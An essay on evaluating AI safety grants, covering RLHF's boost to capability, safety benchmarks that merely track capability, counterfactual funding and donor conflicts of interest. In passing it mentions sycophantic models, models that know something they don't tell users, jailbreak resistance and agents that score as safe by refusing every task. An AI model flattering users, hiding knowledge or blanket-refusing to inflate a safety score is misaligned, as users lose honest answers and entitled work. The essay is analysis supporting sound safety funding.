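A grant for guardrails may add little to safety even if the research succeeds. The results may mainly make AI systems more powerful, or the researchers may have been planning to do the same work anyway. Both problems are hard to spot in an application, and applicants have little reason to mention them.

### What human feedback did for safety and for sales

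Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known safety research that also improved a product. OpenAI's alignment team used it to make GPT-3, an early language model, follow users' instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Late that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also relied on the method and reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

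Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). His "wild" guess was that his work there sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought training a model on examples of good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have increasingly turned to human feedback anyway.

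Oliver Habryka, who launched Lightcone Commons in 2026, disagreed in the comments on the post. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as $10 billion of extra investment, and he credited human feedback with most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano credited the free, simple chat page and the public's surprise at how good language models had become.

They agreed more about the size of the effect than about its cause. Habryka put all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent of it, which Christiano accepted. Christiano guessed that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Neither could isolate how much human feedback contributed. OpenAI had released one model trained with human feedback and an earlier one trained on highly rated answers, but the two may also have differed in their other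 training data.

### A test for safetywashing

Safetywashing is presenting capability progress or public relations as safety progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) names grant applications as one cause, because researchers can attract money by describing capability work as safety work. The paper proposes a test of the benchmarks that researchers use to show progress.

Ren and colleagues began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. They used principal component analysis to combine each model's 12 scores into one capability score, with the weights that best separated the models. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the order is the same,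 −1 if it is reversed and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. If two rankings of five models differ only in that the top two are swapped, the correlation is 0.9.

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark with that correlation to capability tracks it about as closely as another capability benchmark would. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

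| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
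| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attacks that people have written | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company could raise its score on one of these by training a larger model, then announce the result as a safety achievement.

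Truthfulness matters even if it correlates highly with models' general ability. But if it will improve anyway as models grow, a grant may do more good on a problem that stays the same or gets worse with growth, such as sycophancy. A high correlation also doesn't show that a particular method failed. The Brier score, which measures the quality of a model's probability estimates, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across chat models, but researchers can still use it to compare two methods on the same model, because the model's general ability then stays much the same.

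The size of the score differences between models matters too. If weak and strong models score nearly the same, a targeted method could improve the score far more than extra capability would, even if ranking the models by score closely matches ranking them by capability. One of the paper's authors made this point in a discussion of *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*.

A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation near zero.

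### What later tests found

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) partly confirmed the result using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. The models' rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability, positively or negatively, than to one another.

Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks for the same safety property often disagreed about which models were best. How a benchmark was graded could matter more than what it was meant to measure. Tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tended to agree with one another when they used a language model as the judge. Desai and colleagues caution that a safety property may have several parts, so two good tests of it can disagree. For a funder, improvement on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of improvement on another.

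A safety benchmark's correlation with general capability can depend on how the benchmark is scored. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. R-Judge's correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71 when the score averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when it counted only how many safe records the model recognised.

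R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a fraction p of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

With p at 0.527, that program scores 0.69, which beats five of the 21 models tested.

Small samples also mislead. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A funder should therefore distrust an applicant's claim that a benchmark is independent of capability if it rests on only a handful of models.

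An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of eight models operating phones, found that general capability correlated at 0.91 with one of the study's measures and only 0.24 with another.

The most useful evidence for a grant is a comparison of the same model with and without the proposed method, on both safety and capability. Comparing the gain with what a larger model achieves without the method shows how much of the gain is due to the method.

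### Why a guardrail may need to improve the product

If funders supported only research with no commercial value, companies might ignore the results. Christiano adds that safety researchers who avoided anything useful would never learn to turn ideas into working systems. He wanted to study harder methods, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, but many researchers thought even basic training on human ratings was impractical. Building the basic version showed that it worked and let people study how it fails.

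Suppose a guardrail costs 10 to develop and 1 to install, and a company would gain 5 from using it. The company won't develop the guardrail, but will install it if someone else develops it. If the company would gain 12, it has reason to develop the guardrail itself, and a grant may add nothing. If it would gain only 0.5, it won't install even a free guardrail unless a law or a customer requires it. Grants for methods that companies adopt voluntarily therefore do the most good when the benefit to the product would cover the cost of installation but not the cost of research.

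This argument doesn't justify every project that improves a product. It wouldn't justify a proposal to make a chatbot's answers more popular, for example. Christiano himself denies that progress on human feedback is automatically progress on safety, and he wants researchers to explain which important failure their work addresses. He favours work on rare, high-stakes failures and on cases where a model appears to know something it isn't telling its users.

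### Work that would have happened anyway

One commenter told Christiano that if companies would have developed human feedback without him, his work had achieved nothing. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or differently, matters. He is right, but this applies to harms as well as benefits. If a grant brings a method forward by a year, the funder should count a year of extra safety and a year of extra capability, and not let the applicant claim the whole safety gain while dismissing the capability gain as inevitable.

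Funders usually see only what happened to the people they paid. Suppose a training course costs $30,000 per place and 80 of its 100 graduates go into safety work. The apparent cost is $37,500 per researcher. If 60 percent of the applicants who narrowly missed a place also went into safety, the course probably added about 20 researchers, at $150,000 each. That is four times the apparent cost, though the course may still be worth the money.

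Following up rejected applicants would show whether funded work would have happened without the grant. Comparing them with funded applicants is fairer if the funder draws lots among those whom reviewers rate equally. For a single research project, the funder can ask for the team's existing budget and a written account of what the team will do if the application fails. Applicants have reason to exaggerate their need, so the funder should check later what the rejected teams did.

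Jaan Tallinn offered Lightcone Commons $10 million on condition that other funders gave $10 million, according to Manifund. A condition like this can attract new donors, but it can also draw in money that others had already set aside for safety. To find out whether the money was new, Tallinn would need to know what the other funders gave to safety elsewhere before and after the offer.

### When a company cuts its own spending

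Suppose a company spends 20 on protecting its agents from hidden instructions, and a foundation gives university researchers 5 to work on the same problem. If the company responds by moving 5 of its own money to capability research, total spending on the guardrail is still 20, and the foundation has in effect paid for capability research.

Published budgets could show whether outside funding replaces companies' own safety spending, if they divided that spending by topic and went back several years. A fall in company spending on the topics that outsiders had begun to fund, with no similar fall elsewhere, would suggest that it does. No frontier company publishes figures that detailed. The French evidence that government research money led companies to spend more of their own is encouraging, but it concerned research that companies could profit from.

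A foundation that funds a joint project with a company can require the company to maintain its own budget. It cannot set that condition when it funds outsiders, so it is safer to fund work the company probably wouldn't pay for, such as an investigation of the company's own failures. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, an undated page from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, argues that companies favour research that suits their strengths, such as tests of large models, and neglect alignment theory and the study of how small models work inside. Companies' priorities may have changed since, so a funder should check them first.

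Company gifts can also be for show. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a safety fund of "$10 million+". Anthropic spent that much on compute every five hours in the first half of 2026. Manifund reports that the fund has named no new grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down. Its grants may have paid for good research, but a one-off gift of that size is little evidence of how much its donors care about safety.

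### Donors with something to lose

A company that funds safety research can influence it without asking for anything. Researchers may choose topics the company likes, or soften criticism because they hope for another grant. The company may also prefer findings that favour its own products or hurt its competitors.

Shareholders and employees can have the same conflict. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's agents, relies on Coefficient Giving, and that Coefficient expects much of its new money to come from people who get rich when OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares. This gives others a reason to wonder whether the investigators held back, though it doesn't mean that they did.

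Anthropic's shares have since begun trading, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), that valuation made the founders' pledges worth $112 billion, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. If a damaging safety finding lowered the share price by a tenth, the founders' pledges would lose about $11 billion in value, six times what philanthropic funders expect to give to safety in 2026. A nonprofit hoping for some of that money might hesitate to publish such a finding even if no donor objected.

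### Three safeguards in use

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, more than a fifth of the fund, but the UK AI Security Institute chooses the projects. According to Business Today, OpenAI says its money doesn't influence the choice. This arrangement keeps OpenAI from picking favourites or rejecting critics, but applicants can still guess what OpenAI would like, and OpenAI could decline to give again. The institute also needs companies' cooperation to test their models, so it is less independent of them than a panel that only selected projects would be.

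Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy, so nobody at those AI companies can threaten to withdraw a gift. But Manifund's description of the rule doesn't mention outside investors who own AI shares. Astralis also turns away employees who are worried about their own employer, and it will forgo more money as Anthropic's staff begin to give.

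Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to advance its charitable aims. As standard practice, it now plans to donate any shares to the Against Malaria Foundation as soon as it receives them. That way it keeps no financial interest and won't gain if a policy it supports makes those companies more valuable.

The separation is incomplete because Coefficient was already a major donor to the malaria charity. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) describes Coefficient as a supporter of 15 years that had made its largest grant ever, for mosquito nets, that August. If the donated shares rise in value and Coefficient gives the charity less cash as a result, it has more left for its other causes and so still benefits from the rise. It could prevent this by setting its cash gifts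 without regard to the share price.

The rule also doesn't cover the holdings of the funder's main donors. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, into a nonprofit vehicle, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. They can't keep the profit, but a rise in Anthropic's value gives them more to donate.

Donating shares doesn't remove a funder's personal ties to AI companies. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the company's founders. The article also discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. Coefficient's chief executive told Semafor that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". To address personal ties, Coefficient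 could publish which staff have close ties to AI companies and keep those staff out of decisions that affect the companies.

### The case for taking company money

Companies create the risk, so it is fair for them to pay to reduce it. They can also supply models and computing power that a foundation can't buy. Refusing their money may leave it for capability research. OpenAI argues that outside teams can pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, which is a good reason for it to pay people it doesn't control.

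Company money doesn't always prevent criticism. Three members of Desai's team work at Microsoft Research, and others acknowledge support from OpenAI, Google, Coefficient or the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Their study found that a bias score often reported in commercial model releases tracks reasoning better than it tracks bias. This is a reason not to dismiss work because of who paid for it, though one critical paper can't show what other researchers left out.

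Company money is fairly safe for general methods, such as a mathematical theory of how models learn, if outsiders choose the projects and researchers are free to publish. But it is a poor way to fund an evaluation of the company's own model or advice on how governments should regulate it.

### Checking one proposal

In a hypothetical proposal, a nonprofit asks for $3 million to employ six researchers for two years. The nonprofit says its method, which makes an AI agent check each planned action for possible harm, raised a safety score from 70 to 82. A frontier company will lend the nonprofit compute if the company can approve the resulting papers before publication. A funder could make five checks.

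1. Compare the same model with and without the method. The score of 82 came from a newer model than the score of 70. The newer model scores 78 without the method, so the method accounts for 4 of the 12 points.
2. Look for a cheap way to get the score. An agent that refused every task would do no harm. Here the agent completes 60 percent of harmless tasks with or without the method, so extra refusals don't explain the gain.
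3. Ask who would use the result. Two companies say they would install the method if it added less than 3 percent to running costs, but neither plans to develop it. It is therefore in the middle range, where a grant can help.
4. Find out what happens without the grant. Another funder already pays two of the six researchers to do this work. The full $3 million would buy only four additional researchers, whose share of the cost is $2 million.
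5. Separate the company from the findings. The company may lend compute and ask for 30 days to fix a security flaw, but it may not block a paper.

The funder offers $2 million, plus $150,000 for an independent team to attack the method on a model that the applicants haven't seen. It pays the first million at the start and the second after a year, if that model still does better with the method than without it.
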